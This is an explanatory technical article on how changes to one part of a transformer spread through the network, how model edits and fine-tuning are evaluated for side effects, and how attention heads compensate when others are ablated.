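# Keeping a Neural Network's Overall Behaviour Stable When One Part of It Is Changed

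## What does it mean to change one part of a network and keep the rest stable?

A neural network is a large calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training on data. After training, developers often want to change one part of the network, perhaps to correct an outdated fact in a language model, switch off a part to see what it was doing, teach the model a new task, or replace a part with one that needs less computation. In each case they want the rest to keep working as before. An ordinary network's design doesn't guarantee this, because its parts pass numbers to one another, and a part that receives different numbers will usually produce different ones.

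Much of the research on this problem concerns the transformer, the design behind current large language models.

### Components and modules

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then goes through a series of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this process in a way that much later work has adopted. Each layer takes in the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The vector is therefore a running sum, which they call the residual stream:

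final vector = token vector + output 1 + output 2 + … + output n

Each output depends on the sum of everything before it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine which token is likely to come next. Real models also rescale the vector before each layer processes it, which this simple description omits.

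Each layer is either an attention layer or an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer consists of heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's. Each head's attention weights determine how much it takes from each token. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. An MLP layer processes each position separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons.

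A component is any part of a network with its own output, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatise on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes components, where computation happens, from features, which are directions in the residual stream that carry information. The distinction matters because a developer who wants to remove a feature cannot count on finding one component that handles it alone.

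A module is a group of components that does one job and exchanges little with the rest of the network. *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey by Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), defines modularity as a correspondence between strongly interconnected components and the functions they perform. Every transformer has components, because they are built into its architecture. Whether it also has modules is an empirical question, and the survey cites evidence on both sides. Some analyses find clusters of neurons that look like modules in ordinary networks, while other work finds that networks tend not to reuse the same sub-network for similar sub-tasks.

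### Four interventions

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average, or the component's output on another input, and leaves the weights unchanged. The last of these is called activation patching. Researchers use ablation mainly to test what a component contributes. The choice of substitute matters. *AtP* (2024), a paper on locating behaviour in components, excludes zeros and averages from its definition because the running model may never produce such values.

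A weight edit is a small, targeted change to the weights, usually to alter one fact. The well-known methods ROME and MEMIT modify the weights in MLP layers that appear to hold the fact.

Fine-tuning continues a network's training on a small set of new examples. The developer chooses the examples, and the training procedure determines the weight changes, which may occur anywhere in the network.

Replacement takes out a whole component and puts another in its place, for instance a smaller one or one that somebody trained separately.

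All four changes shift a component's output by some vector d. For ablation and replacement, d is the new output minus the old one. For an edit that adds a matrix ΔW to a weight matrix, d is ΔW times the weight matrix's input vector, so d varies with the input. Fine-tuning shifts the outputs of many components at once.

### How a local change spreads

Suppose an early component's output shifts by d. The running sum now contains d, and so does the input of every later component. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the stream stays there unless some later layer removes it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study that reads out the contents of the stream, gives the standard way to calculate what follows. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, a small shift at one token's position propagates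 through the remaining layers and moves the final vector at that position and at every later one. To a first approximation the relation is linear:

change in output ≈ J × d

Here J, the Jacobian, is a table of sensitivities. It records how much each number in the output moves when each number in the stream moves a little. J covers every route from the changed component to the output, both the direct one, where d simply stays in the sum, and the indirect ones through later components. (Some indirect routes carry an opposite sign and offset part of the damage, an effect known as self-repair.)

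Two shifts of the same size can change the output by different amounts if their directions differ. For example, suppose the stream has only two numbers, the output is a single number, such as the score of the token "Paris", and J = (2, 0). A shift of d = (0, 1) changes the score by 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, while a shift of d = (1, 0) changes it by 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2.

But J is specific to one input. On another prompt it might be (0, 3), and the shift (0, 1), which was harmless before, would add 3 to the score. The study of the workspace averages J over a thousand prompts, which suits finding what a vector generally makes a model say. An average can mislead when the goal is stability, because a large rise on some prompts and an equally large fall on others can average to zero.

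The formula also fails for large shifts. Suppose the true score is 2x + y², where x and y are the two numbers in the stream. At the starting point (0, 0) the sensitivities are still (2, 0), so the formula predicts that changing y has no effect on the score. This is nearly right for a shift of 0.1 in y, which changes the score by only 0.01, but a shift of 3 changes it by 9.

Attention has this kind of curvature built in. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α), which is about 4.6 for α = 0.01. A straight-line estimate of the weight after that rise is below 0.06, but the true value is about 0.5.

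Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the linear estimate with the measured effect of patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five most influential components, the average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, ranked seventh by its true effect but twenty-seventh by the estimate. Most of the error came from the network downstream of the changed component, and the component's own curvature barely predicted it. Adding the next term of the expansion, which captures the curvature at the starting point, usually helped. On one task with Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the error from 20 to 8 per cent. On a task with the smaller Pythia-410M, the error rose from 22 to 47 per cent because the shifts were too large for that correction as well. *Correcting Attribution Patching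 with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that the errors are concentrated, with four components accounting for 80 per cent of the total in its GPT-2 test. The linear estimate is therefore a fair guide for most small changes, but it is poor for a few important components and does not prove that a change is safe.

### Three remedies

If the change in output is about J × d, there are three places to intervene.

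One can keep d in directions where J is zero or nearly zero, as with the shift (0, 1) above. This is simple at the end of the network, where only the unembedding remains. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) shows that even a large shift there barely changes the output if the unembedding gives its direction almost no weight. Earlier in the network, the requirement is much stricter. The direction must lie in what *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls the null space of all later components, meaning that a shift along it affects none of them. There may be few such directions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

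Weight edits allow a variant of this remedy. Since d equals ΔW times the incoming vector, a developer can choose ΔW so that d is exactly zero for a stored set of inputs. The curvature downstream then makes no difference for those inputs, because nothing has shifted. For other inputs, d may not be zero.

Another option is to let d happen and change the downstream part so that the sum stays the same. Suppose a component outputs a number a, and the only later component that uses it multiplies it by 2. If a modification doubles the output to 2a, halving the multiplier to 1 restores the old result on every input. If fifty components use that number, all fifty need the correction. If the modification replaces a with something from which a cannot be recovered, such as a constant zero, no change to the multiplier can restore the old result, and the missing information has to come from elsewhere in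 the network.

The last remedy is to design the network, before training, so that few parts receive input from the one that will be changed. Most entries of J that connect that part to the rest are then zero by construction. Pfeiffer and colleagues describe networks in which a routing function selects a few modules for each input, and in which developers can update a module without changing the other parameters. The network's answer stays exactly the same for any input that never reaches the changed module. Other answers may still change, because later parts receive the module's new output even though their own parameters are the same. Layers in ordinary transformers also differ in how much they affect later ones. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found, by skipping layers, that those in the second half of a model influence later computations much less than early layers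 do, though they matter just as much for the final prediction.

### Stable with respect to what?

A change with J × d = 0 on every input is perfectly stable, but it is useful only when the aim is to leave behaviour alone, as when a developer swaps a component for an equivalent that needs less compute. An edit or a round of fine-tuning has to alter some behaviour, and other changes ought to follow from that alteration. A definition of "stable" therefore has to specify which behaviour should change and which should stay the same.

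*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. If an edit names Boris Johnson as the British prime minister, the claim that Theresa May holds the office is within its scope, even though the edit doesn't mention her. A successful edit gives the new correct answer inside the scope and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged outside it. Changes outside the scope are called side effects, and locality, which takes some care to measure, is the degree to which an edit avoids them. The hard cases outside the scope are inputs that closely resemble the edit. For example, correcting the class of one warship should not change the model's answer about another.

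*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the footballer Lionel Messi as an example. A developer edits a language model to change the team it gives for him from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami.

When Messi's team is edited, some answers clearly have to change. The model should give the new team however the question is phrased and whichever version of his name it uses. It should also give the new league and the new club's home stadium when asked about them. His date of birth, his mother's name and the teams of his former teammates in Paris clearly have to stay the same. Cohen and colleagues based a benchmark of 5,000 edits on this distinction. Four of its six criteria test what should follow from an edit, and two test what should stay the same. The benchmark only tests facts within two steps of the edited one, because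 the consequences can extend much further.

It is harder to decide whether Messi's country of residence should change. Cohen and colleagues list it among the facts that might change, which is a sensible guess for a move from Paris to Miami, but the guess relies on how footballers live and does not follow logically. The edit also leaves unclear whether Messi *ever* played for Paris. He did if the edit records a transfer, but perhaps not if it corrects a mistake in the training data, and the instruction "Messi plays for Inter Miami" does not specify which is meant.

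Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that such cases are common and that philosophers have struggled with them for decades under the name of belief revision. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to share a nationality, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be several possible addresses and little reason to prefer one. The right answer also depends on what else the model takes to be true. Hase and colleagues could get exact targets only in a partly artificial setting, where they trained a small model on a generated corpus and calculated what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data. Even in this setting, the edited model's probabilities diverged from the ideal ones.

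Fixed rules can still get the consequences of an edit wrong. *ChainEdit* (2025) works out these consequences with logical rules, including one that a person's mother is the father's spouse. When an edit makes Carol Alice's father, the method therefore also makes Carol's wife, Mary, Alice's mother, although Mary may be her stepmother.

Researchers disagree about which consequences of an edit count as damage. Cohen and colleagues use "ripple effects" for the changes that a good edit should bring about. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses the same phrase for a side effect that editing methods should eliminate completely. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, divided ripple effects into two kinds and measured both on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion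 parameters. Averaged over five editing methods, 63 per cent of the related facts that should have changed did so, while 65 per cent of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. These facts are close to the edit, where errors are most likely, so the second figure is weak evidence about the model as a whole. It does show that current methods can change too much as well as too little.

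Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, and they define it with examples marked as inside or outside. Most evaluations do something similar. If an edit that moves Messi's career to Florida also changes the model's answer about where he lives, it can pass one test and fail another, depending on who wrote the examples.

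## How can one tell whether the rest of the behaviour stayed the same?

Nobody can test a language model on every possible input before and after a change, so a developer has to choose a sample of inputs and a number that summarises the difference. A poor choice of either can hide serious damage.

### Scores for an edit

Research on weight edits usually reports three scores: success on the edited prompt, generalisation to paraphrases of it, and locality. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for two common conventions, one stricter than the other.

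The lenient convention counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. If the edited model gives Inter Miami 2 per cent and Paris Saint-Germain 1 per cent as Messi's team, the edit passes, even though the model will probably name another club. The strict convention measures what fraction of the new answer's tokens the model ranks first. Generalisation scores apply the same two tests to paraphrases. Both conventions measure locality with prompts about related facts that should not change, counting those on which the model ranks every token of the right answer first.

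Scores depend heavily on the choice of convention. After Kwon and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, the edits scored 83 per cent on paraphrases by the lenient test and 44 per cent by the strict one. Locality was 48 per cent. The locality score means little without the unedited model's score, because the test counts correct answers, which the model may not have known before the edits.

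### What locality tests miss

The control facts in a locality test usually come from the same distribution as the edits. If the edits concern footballers' clubs and politicians' birthplaces, the controls do too. A model can therefore pass the test even if it has lost the ability to do arithmetic or write a program.

This criticism goes back to experiments that tested edited models on unrelated tasks. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL and two Llama models and measured their performance on general tasks as edits accumulated. According to Kwon and colleagues' summary, a single editing pass that changed less than one per cent of LLaMA-1's parameters brought accuracy outside the edited domain close to zero. They also cite Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), who found that successive edits with MEMIT reduced mathematical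 problem-solving to zero, and Chhetri, Siddique and Farooq (2025), who found that edits to code models cut the share of syntactically valid programs by up to 86 percentage points.

Kwon and colleagues saw the same pattern in newer models. After 20,000 edits with a standard set-up, Qwen3-8B solved only 10.9 per cent of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, while its scores on general knowledge and common sense stayed near their old level. The edited model was useless for the mathematics task, though it may have lost the expected format as well as the reasoning, because the marking required an exact match with the final answer.

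Locality scores can even rank two edited models in the wrong order. MEMIT uses a sample of text to estimate what it should preserve. With Wikipedia as the sample, the edited OLMo-2 scored 48.1 per cent on locality, 35.2 on mathematics and 14.0 on code. With a sample that matched the model's training data, it scored 45.5, 48.5 and 23.8. A developer who chose by locality would have picked the first version, which scored 13 points lower on mathematics.

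Adding benchmarks from distant domains helps, but no list of benchmarks covers everything a large model can do. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) avoided this problem by training small models only on artificial facts. In the simplest version, 120,000 invented subjects each had six attributes, and a model with 31 million parameters recalled 95 per cent of the attributes. Because the researchers had generated all the facts, they could check directly how an edit affected the rest.

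Changing a single fact left the others largely intact, but making the model give one fixed value for an entire attribute cut accuracy on the remaining facts to between 70 and 80 per cent. In another version, where two attributes always agreed in the training data, ROME changed the first attribute every time but the second only 90 per cent of the time. A third version contained chains of the form "Mary works at Acme, Acme is in Springfield, Mary lives in Springfield", and editing the first link almost never changed the last. These models are far simpler than a real language model, so the percentages won't apply to one.

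### Answers lost and answers gained

Benchmarks have another weakness, which is that they usually report one average. Suppose an old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The new one loses 60 of these and gains 80 others:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

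Accuracy rises from 80 to 82 per cent, but the new model gets 60 items wrong that the old model answered correctly. These are called negative flips. Dividing them by the 800 items that the old model answered correctly gives a negative flip rate of 7.5 per cent. Some papers divide by all 1,000 items and would report 6 per cent, so one has to check the denominator before comparing rates.

The improvement could also be due to chance. If each of the 140 changed answers had been equally likely to get better or worse, a gap of 20 or more would still occur about one time in ten.

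Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Surgery*, pointed out this problem in fine-tuned models and proposed a consistency score, the correlation between a model's scores on individual items before and after a change. It is 1 if the scores keep the same pattern, and about 0.55 in the example above. When they fine-tuned a classifier of film reviews to respond to a hidden trigger word, its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 93.6 to 93.3 per cent, but its consistency was 0.70. When they taught a dialogue model a new greeting, its average overlap with reference replies fell from 0.165 to 0.160, and its consistency was 0.157. Overlap is a noisy measure for a single reply, which probably explains part of the very low consistency.

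Flips are also common in real version updates. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, by 2.1 points, but 365 of 1,245 formerly correct answers became wrong. Some of the old answers must have been lucky guesses, which a new model would repeat only by chance. Guessing is a less plausible explanation in mathematics, where the move from Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 raised accuracy by 1.8 points but made 248 of 449 formerly correct answers wrong. A new release changes weights throughout the network, so a single edit should normally cause fewer flips. Developers can train a new version in ways that reduce flips, but they still need item-by-item results to know whether the training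 worked.

### Changes in the output probabilities

A model's probabilities can shift a good deal before its answer changes. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures this shift. If p is the old model's probability for a token and q is the new model's, then

KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical. It grows when the new model gives little probability to tokens that were likely under the old one. For longer texts, both models score the same sequence and the developer averages the result over its positions. The method needs no answer key, so it works on any text, including a log of real requests.

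The size of the KL does not reliably show whether the model's preferred answer has changed. Suppose a question has two options, A and B. If the old model gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the new one gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the preferred answer changes from A to B, but the KL (with natural logarithms) is only 0.0008. If the probabilities move from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.70 and 0.30, the KL is 0.31, almost 400 times as large, but the preferred answer is still A.

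KL also measures the size of a change, but not whether the change was for the better. Sheng and Lu's results with a symmetric measure related to KL illustrate this. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the measure ranked a randomly chosen answer that became wrong above a randomly chosen one that stayed correct at least 94 per cent of the time. Over all questions, the figure fell to between 67 and 77 per cent, because a large shift can also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

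The average shift can also be small when behaviour changes a lot on a few prompts. A mean KL of 0.001 over 10,000 prompts could come from a tiny shift on all of them, or from a KL of 1 on ten prompts and no shift on the rest. The second case may well be a failure that matters, so the prompts with the largest KL are worth reading.

### Can one predict which answers will break?

If an easily computed signal identified the likely flips, a developer could send those requests to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested this idea on five updates within model families and six benchmarks. They took the most probable token at each step, so random sampling could not cause a flip.

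Their baseline was the new model's confidence, meaning the probability of the option it chose or, for longer answers, the average log-probability of the tokens it wrote. They then added one signal at a time and checked whether it helped rank flips above unbroken answers on held-out items. One signal was likelihood drift, the difference between the log-probabilities that the old and new models assign to the same text.

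In the table below, random ranking would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. Each range covers the five updates, and the last column uses the text that the new model wrote.

| Benchmark | Formerly correct answers lost | Ranking by confidence | Change after adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 25–29% | 0.82–0.85 | not applicable |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 29–47% | 0.65–0.74 | not applicable |
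| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3–24% | 0.62–0.78 | −0.07 to +0.04 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5–55% | 0.57–0.68 | −0.01 to +0.08 |
| HumanEval (code) | 10–25% | 0.42–0.80 | −0.11 to +0.22 |
| MBPP (code) | 10–14% | 0.62–0.79 | −0.02 to +0.10 |

Confidence worked well on MMLU-Pro, and likelihood drift helped most often on harder mathematics and code. No signal was best across all tasks and updates, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. The HumanEval results are weak evidence because each update produced only 10 to 17 flips there.

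These rankings also assume that one knows which of the old answers were correct, which nobody does in deployment. When Sheng and Lu dropped this assumption, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from at least 0.82 to about 0.6, presumably because confidence is also low on questions that both models get wrong.

They then simulated sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. In the best of three cases, this repaired 29 per cent of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three programming problems. In the other two, using the signals that compared the old and new models left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower, because the old model also failed some requests that the new one would have answered correctly. They picked the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who must choose them in advance should expect a smaller benefit.

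### Changes inside the network

With access to the weights, a developer can also compare the old and new models layer by layer. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). One runs the same inputs through both models and makes a table for each, recording how similar every pair of inputs is in that layer. After centring, which subtracts the averages, the two tables K and L give

CKA = sum of (K × L) / √(sum of K² × sum of L²)

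where the sums run over matching entries. A value of 1 means that the layer arranges the inputs in the same way as before, up to rotation and overall scale.

That qualification matters when only one part of a network has changed. In the earlier example with two numbers in the stream and J = (2, 0), suppose a modification swaps the two numbers on every input. The similarities between inputs stay the same, so CKA is still 1, but the score now depends on the wrong number. A change in a direction that later components do not use also misleads, because it lowers CKA but does no harm.

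In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) examined whether the parts that change most are the ones that matter most. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To find the important parts, they applied the linear estimate from the previous section to every connection between components and kept the top 400. When they checked this selection with actual patching, corrupting the 400 connections reduced performance by 79 to 86 per cent, while corrupting 400 random ones reduced it by 44 to 67 per cent.

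CKA showed the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The important connections clustered in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the amount of internal change is only weakly related to causal importance. A small change in an important layer may therefore deserve more of a developer's attention than a large one elsewhere.

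They also found that fine-tuning on one task did more damage to a dissimilar task when the two shared more of their important components. To test whether the sharing caused the damage, they froze the shared components in two of the models and fine-tuned only the other components. In all nine combinations, performance on the dissimilar task was between 2 and 84 per cent better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

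This supports a causal role for the shared components, but less strongly than the range suggests. The gains are relative to a damaged model. If fine-tuning leaves translation at 10 per cent of its former quality, an 80 per cent gain brings it to only 18 per cent. Li and colleagues also report no comparison with freezing an equal number of random components. Freezing any part of a network limits how much fine-tuning can change it, so freezing random components might have given some of the same benefit.

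### Rare behaviours

Some failures are serious even if they happen once in ten thousand requests, and ordinary test sets are too small to find them. Suppose a developer runs 300 independent trials and sees no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when r is about 1 per cent. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A service that receives a million similar requests a day could still give close to 10,000 harmful answers.

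As a rule of thumb, if a behaviour never occurs in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in ten thousand therefore takes about 30,000 trials in which the behaviour never occurs. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, and 300 rewordings of one question do not meet those conditions.

Detecting an increase in an existing rare behaviour is harder still. A developer needs about 23,500 trials on each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

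### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least time and compute, since they can rule out a bad change before the developer runs the rest.

1. Before making the change, write down which answers should change, which should follow from them and which should stay the same. Save the old model's answers and probabilities on all test inputs. If the model samples its answers, run the old version twice to see how often it disagrees with itself.
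2. Test the edited prompt, paraphrases, consequences and neighbouring facts with strict scoring, and compare the results with the unedited model's.
3. Compute the KL divergence on a broad sample of real requests that includes code, mathematics and several languages. Read the prompts with the largest shifts.
4. Run benchmarks far from the subject of the change, and count lost and gained answers separately. When making many edits, repeat this at intervals, because the damage can build up.
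5. If a whole domain has declined, use activation patching to look for the components responsible. CKA can show where the network changed, but it cannot clear a layer of blame.
6. For rare and serious failures, decide on the highest acceptable rate and divide 3 by it to get the minimum number of trials. Even one failure among them means that the test has not established the limit, and the developer needs more trials or a different change.

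## What do the other components do when one is switched off?

Ablating an attention head that clearly helps a model towards its answer often does less harm than expected, because later parts of the network offset part of the damage, an effect called self-repair. The weights stay fixed, so nothing in the network learns or adapts. This differs from biological compensation, in which the nerve cells themselves change, and from the rerouting that can happen when training continues. Self-repair gives a network some stability, but it also makes it harder to find out what a component was doing.

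### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". As Gong, Lu and colleagues recount in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Wang and colleagues (2023) traced much of this behaviour to three heads, called name movers, which help write the right name at the end of the text. When the name movers were switched off, "Mary" kept most of its lead over "John" because eight other heads, called backup name movers, contributed more, having contributed little before.

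McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with that layer's output on another prompt. In their examples, one later attention layer then did more to raise the score of the model's preferred answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, but McGrath and colleagues admit that the name is an exaggeration, since the compensation is incomplete on average.

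The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout would have been an obvious explanation, because it forces a network to learn to work with parts missing.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of prompts for one task. They found self-repair in many of the later layers, but it was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next.

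### Measuring self-repair

To measure self-repair, one has to separate what a head does by itself from what later components do with its output. A head's direct effect is the amount that its output adds to a token's final score, or logit, without passing through any later component. If nothing later in the network depended on the head, ablating it would change the logit by exactly as much as it changed the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the two:

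self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. A researcher replaces its output with one from an unrelated text, and the direct effect drops to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60 per cent of the lost 0.5.

The result can also be negative. If the logit falls by 0.8, later components have lowered it by a further 0.3, presumably because they depend on the head's output. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair.

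They applied the measure to up to a million tokens per model. A head does little on most tokens, so for each head they focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Even on these tokens, the results varied widely around the average. On some, the repair more than made up for the lost direct effect, and the model did better without the head. For many heads, the direct effect on a token was not clearly related to the effect of removing the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

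### Rescaling by the final normalisation layer

One mechanism requires no later head or neuron at all. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final vector by a number S, which is proportional to the vector's length. Ablation usually makes the vector shorter, so the divisor falls to a smaller number S′, and everything left in the vector counts for more. If no other later component changes, the new logit is S/S′ times the sum of the old logit and the change in direct effect. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

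change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the old logit is 15, the head's direct effect was 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 to the old logit, and removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2 per cent change in the length of the vector offsets more than half of the loss because it scales the whole logit, and the head supplied only a small part of that.

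The vector gets shorter because a head that matters for a token tends to write in roughly the same direction as the other components, while its substitute output does not. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. The divisor fell on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99 per cent when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero.

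Rescaling is a limited kind of repair because it multiplies every logit's distance from the average by the same factor. This makes the model more confident in whatever the remaining components favour, but cannot change which token ranks first. Rushing and Nanda still estimate that rescaling accounts for a substantial share, possibly 30 per cent, of the self-repair they measured.

### Components that subtract less

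Late MLP layers often lower the score of the token the model is about to output. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, many of these layers lowered the score less when an earlier attention layer that had been raising it was switched off. Rushing and Nanda traced the effect to small sets of neurons that differ from prompt to prompt.

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.4, for a net contribution of 0.6. When the head is switched off, the neurons stop subtracting 0.4, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 1.0. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.4, although no component has taken over the head's work.

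An attention head can have the same effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites work by McDougall and colleagues on a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of whatever token the model is predicting, a behaviour called copy suppression. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so this head should lower that token's score less.

Gong and colleagues give figures that let us calculate how much such changes matter in the IOI circuit. They measure the margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, and ablate heads by replacing their outputs with zero. The table shows the direct contribution of each group of heads to the margin.

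| Heads | Intact model | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The name movers' direct contribution falls by 2.52, but the margin falls by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Self-repair is therefore about 2.24. The backups supply 1.11 of this, and the other 133 heads supply slightly more, 1.17. As a group, these other heads went from lowering the margin to raising it a little. So roughly half of the recovery comes from heads that nobody had listed as backups. (Both figures include any rescaling by the final normalisation layer.)

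### Finding backups by removing two things at once

Gong and colleagues also compared the effect of removing heads together with the sum of their effects when removed one at a time:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Effect of joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eight backups lowers performance by 0.30 when the name movers are in place, and by a further 1.02 when the name movers have already been removed. Removing all eleven components together lowers performance by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

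An ordinary search for important components tests each one with everything else in place, so it underrates the backups. Gong and colleagues construct a simple case in which such a search cannot work. Let the output be q + (1 − q) × b, where q is 1 if the main component is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is the backup's output, normally 1. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so the sensitivity to the backup is zero, as it would be for a component that the network never uses. When q is 0, the output is b, and removing the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0.

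Their method, conditional co-ablation, tests each candidate u twice, once with a chosen set S of main components present and once with S removed (this S has nothing to do with the divisor above):

score of u = E(z without S − z without S and u) − E(z intact − z without u)

Here z is the list of logits for all tokens. E measures the size of a change in that list. It is the variance of the changes across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts:

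E(v) = average over prompts of Σ p × (v − mean of v)²

E is unaffected by a shift that is the same for every token, since such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it gives little weight to tokens the model would rarely choose. Taking the difference between the two tests cancels the importance a component already had, so a high score means the component matters more after the main set is removed.

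Gong and colleagues used the score to rank the 141 heads other than the name movers, then checked where the eight known backups ranked. The score's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, was 0.941. The best attribution method that measured importance only in the intact model had an AUC of 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so the subtraction improves the ranking considerably. The top eight heads included four of the known backups, and the top twenty included six.

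One objection to this test is that it favours methods that remove the name movers, because researchers originally identified the backups that way. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up another list of five likely backups without removing anything, based on which words the heads attend to and what they write. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list. When they instead removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method does not simply pick out heads that react to any disturbance. But a much simpler method, which looks for heads whose outputs grow and shrink together with those of the name movers, reached 0.93 on the original list with no ablation.

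To test whether the selected heads are responsible for the repair, researchers removed the name movers and froze eight other heads at their outputs from the intact model so that those heads could not respond. Freezing the eight known backups reduced the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the top eight from conditional co-ablation reduced it by 0.90. Freezing eight heads from a gradient-based ranking, none of them a known backup, reduced it by 1.36, so the list of known backups is evidently far from complete.

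The evidence from other models is weaker because no one has a list of their backups. In eight models from six families, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads, which help continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text, along with ten other heads. In every model, removing ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing ten random ones. On average, though, an existing gradient method that uses only the intact model did slightly better, causing 6.86 times the random damage compared with 6.70 for conditional co-ablation. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, the co-ablation score agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

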